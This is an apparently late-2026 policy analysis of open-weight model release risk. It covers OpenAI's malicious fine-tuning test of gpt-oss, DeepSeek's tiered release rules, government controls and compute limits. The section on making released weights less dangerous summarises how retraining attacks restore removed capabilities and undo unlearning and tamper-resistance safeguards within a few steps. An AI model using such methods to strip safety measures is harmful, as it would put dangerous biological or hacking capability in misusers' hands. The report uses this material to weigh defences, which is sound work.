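Finally, the developer records who made the decision, what evidence they used, and who can overrule it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. With open weights, the board has to review the decision before publication, because a release can't be undone. One reasonable rule is to release the weights only if all three bodies agree.

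### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI called its misuse training of gpt-oss "malicious fine-tuning" and performed it on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it published in August 2025. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It then compared the fine-tuned model with its own closed model o3 and with other companies' open-weight models.

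*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, performed about as well. The best models on the test, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. gpt-oss was also weaker than o3 at hacking.

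OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold in both fields, so it judged that gpt-oss was below the threshold too. It concluded that releasing the weights might slightly increase the biological capability of open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier, and it released them. People now download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

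OpenAI's test of a modified model was much more demanding than a test of an unmodified one. OpenAI has better training tools and more skilled staff than almost any attacker, so the result probably overstated the danger from most of them. Outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, reviewed the method.

The conclusion was less secure than the test because it depended on o3's rating. A gap of 1.2 points leaves little room for error if that rating was slightly too generous. OpenAI was also close to the threshold. In July, less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, it had begun treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. o3's record in public use didn't settle the matter either. It had been on sale since April without any known catastrophe, but with filters and account bans that downloaded weights don't have.

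The result also applies only to the retraining methods and tools of 2025. People will still have the weights when both have improved, so someone misusing gpt-oss in 2027 may get more out of it than OpenAI could. A developer can retest a hosted model and withdraw it, but OpenAI can't withdraw the gpt-oss weights, so defenders could use a new test only to learn what to expect.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different problem. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to three points above the best one already available. After n such releases, the total increase can be as large as

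3 × n points.

Five releases, each three points better than the last, could give misusers a model 15 points better than the one they started with. Each developer could still truthfully report that its own release added only a small marginal risk.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, but a model approved for its website and paid interface no longer automatically qualifies for open release. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek is to test the model without the service's filters in four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

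The tests cover what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk enough. A model may be able to deceive people, for example, without tending to do so (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

DeepSeek then places the candidate in one of three tiers for each field. Let c be the candidate's capability, O the capability of the strongest open-weight model, and F the capability of the leading closed models.

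| Tier | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | c < O | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | O ≤ c < F | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters and approval by the ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release. |
| L3 | c ≥ F | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek rates each field separately, so a model that is mediocre overall can still be L3 in hacking. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

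The red-line analysis adds an absolute check to the relative tiers by setting levels of risk that the company must not reach. DeepSeek's five red lines follow a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where the model is used, who poses the threat and which capabilities make the harm possible. For each identified harm, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and how much the model adds, both by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative figure could show when many small increases add up to a large risk, but it will only affect a release if someone is willing to stop the release because of it.

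*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release.

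The main gap is that DeepSeek set no numerical limits. Experts decide how large a safety margin is enough, and the company did not promise to publish their full analysis. Its model cards, the documents that accompany each release, must include a summary of the test results and the reasons for publishing. Outsiders can therefore notice a missing test but can't check whether a margin was adequate.

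The committee is also internal. It can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary, but according to the published accounts, nobody outside the company has a veto. Several of its members work on teams that benefit when a model is released, and 刘 questions whether companies will follow rules they write for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek's commitment to the policy is uncertain. By 4 December the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from a copy that users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text, or it may have reconsidered the policy. Planners should not count on these conditions until the company publishes them again or visibly applies them to a model.

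### Making released weights less dangerous

Instead of choosing between publishing and withholding a dangerous model, a developer may be able to publish one that lacks the dangerous capability. But users can train the capability back in. Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. The value of a protective method therefore depends on how much data, computing and skill an attacker needs to defeat it.

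**Leaving hazardous material out of the training data** has had the best results so far. O'Brien and colleagues published the filtering experiment described earlier in 2025. Their small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

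OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had no visible effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so comparison is difficult. The researchers conclude from the evidence so far that filtering works better when developers remove a whole field of science than when they target a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity.

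Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro removed little of the model's hacking skill. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网, but the announcements don't show how much of that ability will remain.

Filtering also has to happen early, so a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and may then have to start again. Larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that remain, or work it out from harmless ones. For biology, filtering is a promising way to slow down people who have no hazardous information of their own to put in the prompt, but results from small models don't show that it will work on frontier models.

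**Safeguards against later retraining** have held up worst. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes little progress. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards built this way survived hundreds of retraining steps. Qi and colleagues then showed, in work presented in 2025, that modest changes to the attack could break defences that had looked durable. Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Che and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. A developer should give such methods little weight in a release decision unless they survive attacks designed by people other than their inventors.

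**Modular training** keeps risky knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. In principle, the developer could keep the full version on its own servers for vetted biologists. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei called recent work on the method by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising, but gave no results.

Shilov and colleagues had published results for a similar method in December 2025. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only a reserved set of weights, which they later removed. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as with an older unlearning method. The technique also worked better than filtering when articles were mislabelled, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. But seven times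 a small number of steps may still be little work for an attacker, and removing encyclopaedia knowledge from a small model is far easier than removing a skill that a frontier model combines from many subjects.

Whichever of the three methods it uses, the developer still has to retrain the protected model for misuse and test it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Otherwise the developer knows only that the model looks safe before anyone has tried to change it.

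### Deciding without an earlier closed model

An open-weight developer who is five months behind closed models can learn from other people's tests of them. By the time Z.ai was preparing to publish GLM-5.3, UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Glasswing's partners had spent months using it to find flaws. If there is no lag, the open-weight developer may be the first to have the capability, with no test results or record of misuse from a closed model to consult.

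OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. Without o3, it would have needed direct evidence of what people could do with gpt-oss. Such evidence is slow to collect. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and still couldn't detect a moderate effect. The first developer to reach a capability therefore has to wait months for this evidence or set a cautious threshold that it can check with simpler tests.

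If open and closed models are equally strong, O equals F and DeepSeek's L2 tier disappears, so every candidate is either L1, with routine checks, or L3, with the strictest checks.

Suppose a score of 60 means a model gives novices dangerous help with pathogens. The best open-weight model scores 50, the best closed model scores 70, and DeepSeek has a candidate that scores 62. The candidate is L2, so the red-line analysis should reveal the danger. If another company then publishes weights that score 70, the candidate falls to L1 and DeepSeek no longer has to carry out that analysis, even though the candidate is just as dangerous as before.

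A supporter of the tiers would be partly right to reply that withholding the candidate would now achieve little, since misusers can download the stronger model. But the candidate could still put the capability within reach of more people if it runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to retrain. The tiers also become contradictory if open-weight models overtake closed ones, because a candidate stronger than every closed model but weaker than the best open-weight one would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3.

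DeepSeek could fix both problems by running a red-line analysis on every candidate that might be dangerous, whatever its tier. Comparisons with other models would still help it estimate marginal risk, but it could no longer skip checking a candidate's absolute danger because of a low tier.

A developer that reaches a capability first can also create some warning itself, by offering the model only as a hosted service for a time. If it waits for a period s before publishing the weights, and another developer publishes an equivalent after a period u, defenders have

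min(s, u)

to prepare. Five months of hosted service would replace the warning that a five-month lag used to give, provided the developer reported the capability on the first day and nobody else published sooner. The developer would meanwhile risk losing users to a less patient rival, so few companies are likely to wait that long unless their competitors have to wait too.

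## Government limits on open release

A government can make all competing developers within its reach delay the release of model weights. But several measures that officials have considered for open-weight models would not delay any release. For example, US officials reportedly considered banning business use of Chinese models in July 2026, but that ban would apply to weights that anyone can already download.

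### Five measures and their effect on criminals

| Measure | What the government requires | Could it delay a criminal's access to a dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers let officials or approved testers examine a model first | Only while the tests run, unless a bad result has consequences |
| Licensing | Developers get permission before they release a model | Yes, if officials refuse or postpone permission |
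| Ban on publishing weights | Developers keep models above a set level closed | Yes, until someone outside the ban publishes an equivalent |
| Ban on using foreign models | Businesses or public bodies stop using models from certain countries | No |
| Disclosure of use | Businesses announce which foreign models they use | No |

Governments can impose tests, licences and publication bans on a developer before it releases a model's weights. After release, they can ban use of the model, but as Amodei pointed out in July, such a ban binds legitimate businesses rather than attackers. Anyone else can still download the weights from the internet.

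A ban on use could also weaken defenders such as Hugging Face, whose staff relied on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. There may be other reasons for a ban, such as avoiding dependence on a rival country's suppliers. A ban might also reduce Chinese developers' income and so slow their next models slightly, but people who download free weights mostly pay the developer nothing.

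A compulsory test delays a release for as long as the testing takes, perhaps 30 days. To delay it further, officials need the legal power to refuse a release, which a licensing requirement gives them. Export controls require a licence to send technology abroad. They work better for a sale to a named customer than for a public download, which reaches every country at once.

### United States

American policy on open weights began with a decision to wait for evidence. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

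NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits. They would set indicators and thresholds and could restrict access to models if the danger grew. NTIA also wanted them to measure the lag, as CAISI now does.

The weakness of this approach, as NTIA acknowledged, is that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the capability. If the lag is zero, thousands of people may already have downloaded that model.

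President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for the tests. According to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American press reports, the framework applies only to closed American models whose hacking skills are "state of the art" on benchmarks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

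Companies submit their models voluntarily, although some industry representatives thought skipping the review was risky. They had reason to worry, because the government had used export controls against Fable and Mythos in June.

The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the left and right wants it published. Small developers can hardly prepare for a test without seeing its standard, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Stan also notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

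Exempting American open-weight models from the framework is defensible while they trail closed models by several months. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind on Raschka's index, so tests of closed models should reveal a new danger first. But if an American company published the weights of a frontier model, the framework would not cover the release, even though nobody could reverse it. Xinhuanet reports that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Someone would have to notice the jump before the weights were published, and the exemption removes the most obvious opportunity to notice it.

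The framework doesn't cover Chinese models, but the administration has considered putting pressure on their users. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea would become a formal rule.

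Such a rule would affect many companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. Two Republican House committee chairs have opened an inquiry and written to several companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. Disclosure could help customers and officials find affected services if someone discovered a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but criminals could still use the model. As of November, the government had imposed no restriction or penalty on Chinese AI companies.

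### China

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and in mid-2026 their government seemed to be moving towards strict limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings where officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. In May, legal experts at a roundtable had proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or within China.

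The proposal that followed in October was much milder on open release. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry published a draft on 16 October that adds 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft prohibits some exports and requires a licence for others. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

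- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are large enough to qualify. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small but qualifies by rank. But the draft hardly affects the published versions of these models, because it exempts technology that is already public.

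Future open releases would be easy too. The commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that they would get automatic licences, in effect as soon as the developer reports the release (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Customers abroad could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs. However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover deploying restricted models overseas. The draft therefore mainly limits private transfers, such as selling an unpublished model to a foreign company.

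The ministries took comments until 15 November, but a registration requirement began on the day of the announcement. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad. On 22 October, six days after registration opened, a state-linked social media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The same account told AI companies to carry on with business as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

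Registration gives Chinese officials notice of a release but is not a safety test. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) mainly asks for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The form suits a sale better than a free download, which has no single recipient. According to CCTV News's (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry says it uses registration to learn about demand for exports and guard against risks.

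One entry in the draft's list of prohibited technologies, the use of AI to generate and alter malicious code, could still stop some open releases. Chinese law does not allow companies to export prohibited technology even with a licence, and a broad reading of the entry might cover a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. The ministry has said nothing to suggest that it intends to read the entry this way.

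The ranking condition is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. A model leaves the top ten when ten better ones appear, but it remains just as useful to a criminal. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. In Toner's terms, China's controls apply to the frontier, while misuse depends on fixed capabilities.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is sure that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that the government has not yet judged the risk unacceptable. Open models have brought China foreign users and prestige, and they challenge the high prices of American companies. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could eventually change the government's mind. They may not have done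 so yet partly because Chinese models are still well behind the best American ones at hacking. If so, Beijing would have more reason to intervene as that gap closed.

### European Union

The EU has the most developed binding rules for powerful open-weight models. Its AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in China's draft.

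Developers of such models must test them, including by simulating misuse, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to a foreign company that offers a model in the EU, including as a download. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

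The Act does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can later order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is a serious power over a hosted service, but by then other people will have copied any published weights.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. Özcan and colleagues point out that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. These precautions are sensible, but users can remove the safeguards and criminals will ignore the warnings.

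If the Commission enforces the Act firmly, a developer with customers in Europe has a reason to test thoroughly and perhaps to delay release, but a Chinese company with no European business has much less reason to do so. Such a company could also exclude European users in its licence, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. That might deter law-abiding companies but would not stop anyone else from downloading the weights.

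### Enforcement when the lag is close to zero

If open-weight models are almost level with the best closed models, several developers may reach a dangerous capability within weeks of one another. A government-imposed delay on open release then works only until the first developer not covered by the rules publishes a model with that capability.

Suppose n developers outside the rules are able to publish such a model, and each has an independent chance p of doing so during the delay. The chance that none of them does is

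(1 − p)^n.

If five developers could break the delay and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the delay holds with a probability of 59%. With ten developers, the probability falls to 35%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a shrinking lag makes enforcement harder, because it leaves more developers close enough to the frontier to break the delay. Few companies outside the US and China could break it today, since Chinese and American developers made all the leading open-weight models of 2026.

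A company might also move abroad to avoid the rules, though its home government may still have power over it. The Chinese start-up Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it was independent again, according to 荣. The companies could still undo the sale after eight months, which would not have been possible with published model weights.

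After publication, a government can still pressure hosting sites and cloud providers. A hosting site can remove the original file and automatically block identical copies. But a user who compresses, retrains or merges a model produces a different file, which that block will miss. People can also distribute a model without a hosting site. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown order.

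A takedown order could also come too late. If a dangerous model were as popular as gpt-oss-120b, an order issued after one week would come after about 700,000 downloads. Many of those would be repeat or automatic downloads, but a few copies are enough to defeat the order. Hosting sites in other countries might ignore it.

Cloud providers are a more promising point of control for the largest models. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more effective. Few people own the hardware needed to run a model like Kimi K3, so most people who want to misuse such a model would have to rent the hardware. A government could order providers not to offer a specific model as a ready-made service, which would remove the easiest way for unskilled users to use it.

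Orders to hosting sites and cloud providers can reduce casual misuse of a released model for some months, but they cannot replace a decision made before release. A skilled attacker could rent bare machines and install the model privately. To detect that, a provider would have to inspect what its customers run, which many hospitals and banks would reject. The orders also become less effective as smaller models that run on ordinary hardware catch up.

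### Whether the US and China could agree on a test

An agreement between the US and China could cover nearly all the developers that now matter. In the simplest version, both governments would test any model above an agreed size before its developer published the weights. They would use the same threshold, such as completing a particular simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. A stronger agreement would also require them to delay the release of any model that reached the threshold.

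After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these announcements mentions open weights or a test before release.

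Chinese and American officials both worry about attacks by non-state actors, which gives their governments a common interest. According to 谢 and 黄, China's ministry justified its controls on malicious code partly by the danger that such actors could acquire the technology, and it offered to work with other countries on the spread of AI and on loss of control.

The United States and China each currently exempt the releases that a common test would have to cover. The American framework leaves out open-weight models, and China plans to license open releases automatically. The American framework is also secret, so China would struggle to adopt its standard. Hacking tests are sensitive because a good set of tasks may reveal which weaknesses a country knows about. Each side might also suspect the other of making little effort to bring out its own models' abilities during testing.

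The distrust between the US and China extends beyond the tests. Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Chinese officials fear Washington will use Mythos against China. Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies found to have copied American models through distillation. China would also give up more than the US by promising to hold back open weights.

A binding agreement to delay open releases therefore looks unlikely soon. The two governments could more plausibly agree to warn each other privately when a model that is about to become public meets an agreed standard. They could send these warnings through the incident channel without revealing their test questions. Western testers can assess a Chinese model through its hosted version before the weights come out, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Even two weeks' notice would let defenders send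 out fixes they had already prepared.

There would be more reason for optimism if the US published its framework and extended it to open-weight models, or if China made its automatic licence depend on a test result. A serious attack on Chinese networks using a Chinese open-weight model might also bring the two countries closer, though the model would already be public by then.

### What the limits would cost

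Opponents argue that limits on open release would hold back research. NTIA found that open weights bring less wealthy groups into AI research and development, because adapting a finished model takes far less skill and computing power than training one. Safety researchers also need weights they can examine and change. A licensing office could give approved researchers private access, but it would have to decide who qualifies, and people at small or foreign universities would probably wait longest.

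Limits on open release also weaken competition. Businesses choose Chinese open-weight models largely because they are cheap and good enough, so removing them would let closed developers charge more. The economic benefit of open-weight models is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study's projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that figure covers software in general. Rules that are expensive to follow can also favour large companies. A $1 million test is a minor expense for Google but could stop a university from publishing anything.

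Countries and organisations would also lose some independence if every frontier model had to stay closed. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to share patients' data with the developer, and nobody else can switch the model off. The June order on Fable and Mythos was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Customers in allied countries had no say in that decision, and more of the world would depend on such decisions if there were no open frontier models.

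The size of these losses depends on how many models the rule covers. If governments delayed only models that had failed a test for catastrophic misuse, researchers and businesses could keep using nearly everything they use now. A general ban on publishing large models would cause all of these losses. American companies would suffer many of them under a ban on using Chinese models, but that ban would not delay criminals' access to the weights.

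## Limiting training compute and distillation

A limit on training compute takes effect while the developer is still gathering chips, whereas limits on release apply to a model that already exists, whose weights somebody could already publish or steal. A compute limit doesn't require testing the finished model, and it covers developers whether they plan an open or a closed release.

### What a large training run needs

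The number of chips needed for a training run is roughly

N = C / (s × u × T).

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- s is the top speed of one chip, in operations per second.
- u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice.
- T is the length of the run in seconds.

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. Including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. Chip makers, builders and electricity suppliers all know about a project of that size months before training starts. A government that learns of the run can order the developer to stop before any finished weights exist.

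Requiring developers to report large training runs is attractive if open-weight models don't lag behind closed ones, because the notice doesn't depend on a closed model reaching a capability first. If a developer had to report a 90-day run on its first day, officials would have about three months' notice, three times what the American framework for testing before release allows. But they would know only that a large model was coming. Officials would learn even less from power and chip orders, because a data centre that runs models for customers looks much like one that trains them.

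### Thresholds, chip controls, customer checks and caps

Under a reporting threshold, developers must tell officials about training runs above a stated size. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

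A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. No major government has imposed one. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, proposed a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. That is very low by current standards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used four times as much compute.

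| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | The cap proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, as estimated by Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | The level at which the EU presumes systemic risk |
| 4 × 10^25 | OpenAI's o1, by a speculative Epoch AI estimate |
| 10^26 | Biden's reporting threshold, and one of the licence conditions in China's draft |

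Chip export controls restrict hardware rather than training runs. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the limits have not tightened every year. In January, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. In May the bureau reminded exporters that they also need a licence to sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a requirement since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

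A developer can also rent chips, so governments have begun to require checks on customers. Under the January rule, exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, as *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains. Exporters must also verify that the cloud service limits transfers of model weights.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

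The compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling, as researchers find better training methods and data. Suppose a capability first costs C FLOP and the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years it costs C / g^t. A developer with a budget of B FLOP can reach the capability when C / g^t equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

If a capability first requires 10^27 FLOP and a developer has only 10^26, the ratio is 10 and the developer has to wait ln(10) / ln(g) years. If g is 3, the wait is 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. If g is 10, it is exactly one year.

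The best-known estimate of g comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. In 2024 they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months.

| Halving time | g | Wait for a developer with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.9 years |
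| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.4 years |

These rates may be out of date. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began training models to reason through problems step by step, which brought a sudden gain. If Epoch AI's two estimates are right, DeepSeek roughly matched o1 with a tenth of the compute, four months after OpenAI previewed it. Nobody expects that pace to last for years, but an average rate can badly mislead someone who plans around one capability.

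Budgets grow as well. If the developer's compute doubles every year while g is 3, the wait falls from 2.1 years to about 15 months. Chip controls can slow that growth, and the formula gives a rough value for doing so. Cutting a developer's budget by a factor k adds

ln(k) / ln(g) years

to the wait. Halving the budget adds about 7.6 months if g is 3, and 3.6 months if g is 10. Either would be valuable to someone who needs half a year to fix a network, though neither comes close to permanent denial.

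A compute cap has to fall over time to keep working. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP just prevents some capability today and g is 3, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 after three years, roughly the size of the R1 run. After five years it would have to be about 4 × 10^23, and inspectors would be looking for clusters of little more than a hundred H100s. Toner describes this problem with fixed-capability targets. She calls chip export controls useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters. She also thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

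### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. A new American rule aims to stop this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's press release is dated 15 November. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press report from 16 November, wrote that the rule took effect immediately, but BIS only filed it for public inspection that day.

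Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, in a single data centre or several that work as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government fears that chips sold there will end up elsewhere.

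Twelve million units is about 760 H100s, going by Nvidia's published speeds. At 40% of top speed, these chips would need five months to repeat the R1 run, just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is low enough to block a frontier training run and still allows a good deal of fine-tuning and experimentation. A company might rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, although training one model across them would be difficult.

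People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). It has not lost all of it yet, and BIS may grant some licences. If the gap did stretch to a year, and closed models reached a new capability at a random point in Moonshot's cycle, the average wait for its next major release would rise from three months to six. The lag would grow by three months only if nobody else published an equivalent sooner and Moonshot did not add the capability in a smaller update, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

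Z.ai is already adapting. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but one person told Reuters that the rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Z.ai says a new design lets the smaller model match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the chip shortage has encouraged efficiency gains that make compute limits less effective.

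### How distillation shortens the wait

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the original technical sense of distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that hosted services do not reveal those probabilities, so in practice developers copy text. This saves them the cost of finding good answers by trial and error or paying experts to write them.

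The teacher's reasoning can be much more useful than its final answers for training a student model. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight Llama model on the output of three closed models. Before this training, it scored under 1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised that to 3%, and adding the reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%. How much the reasoning helps evidently depends on the skill, because on MATH, a harder set, the student scored 11% with answers alone and 12% to 16% with reasoning.

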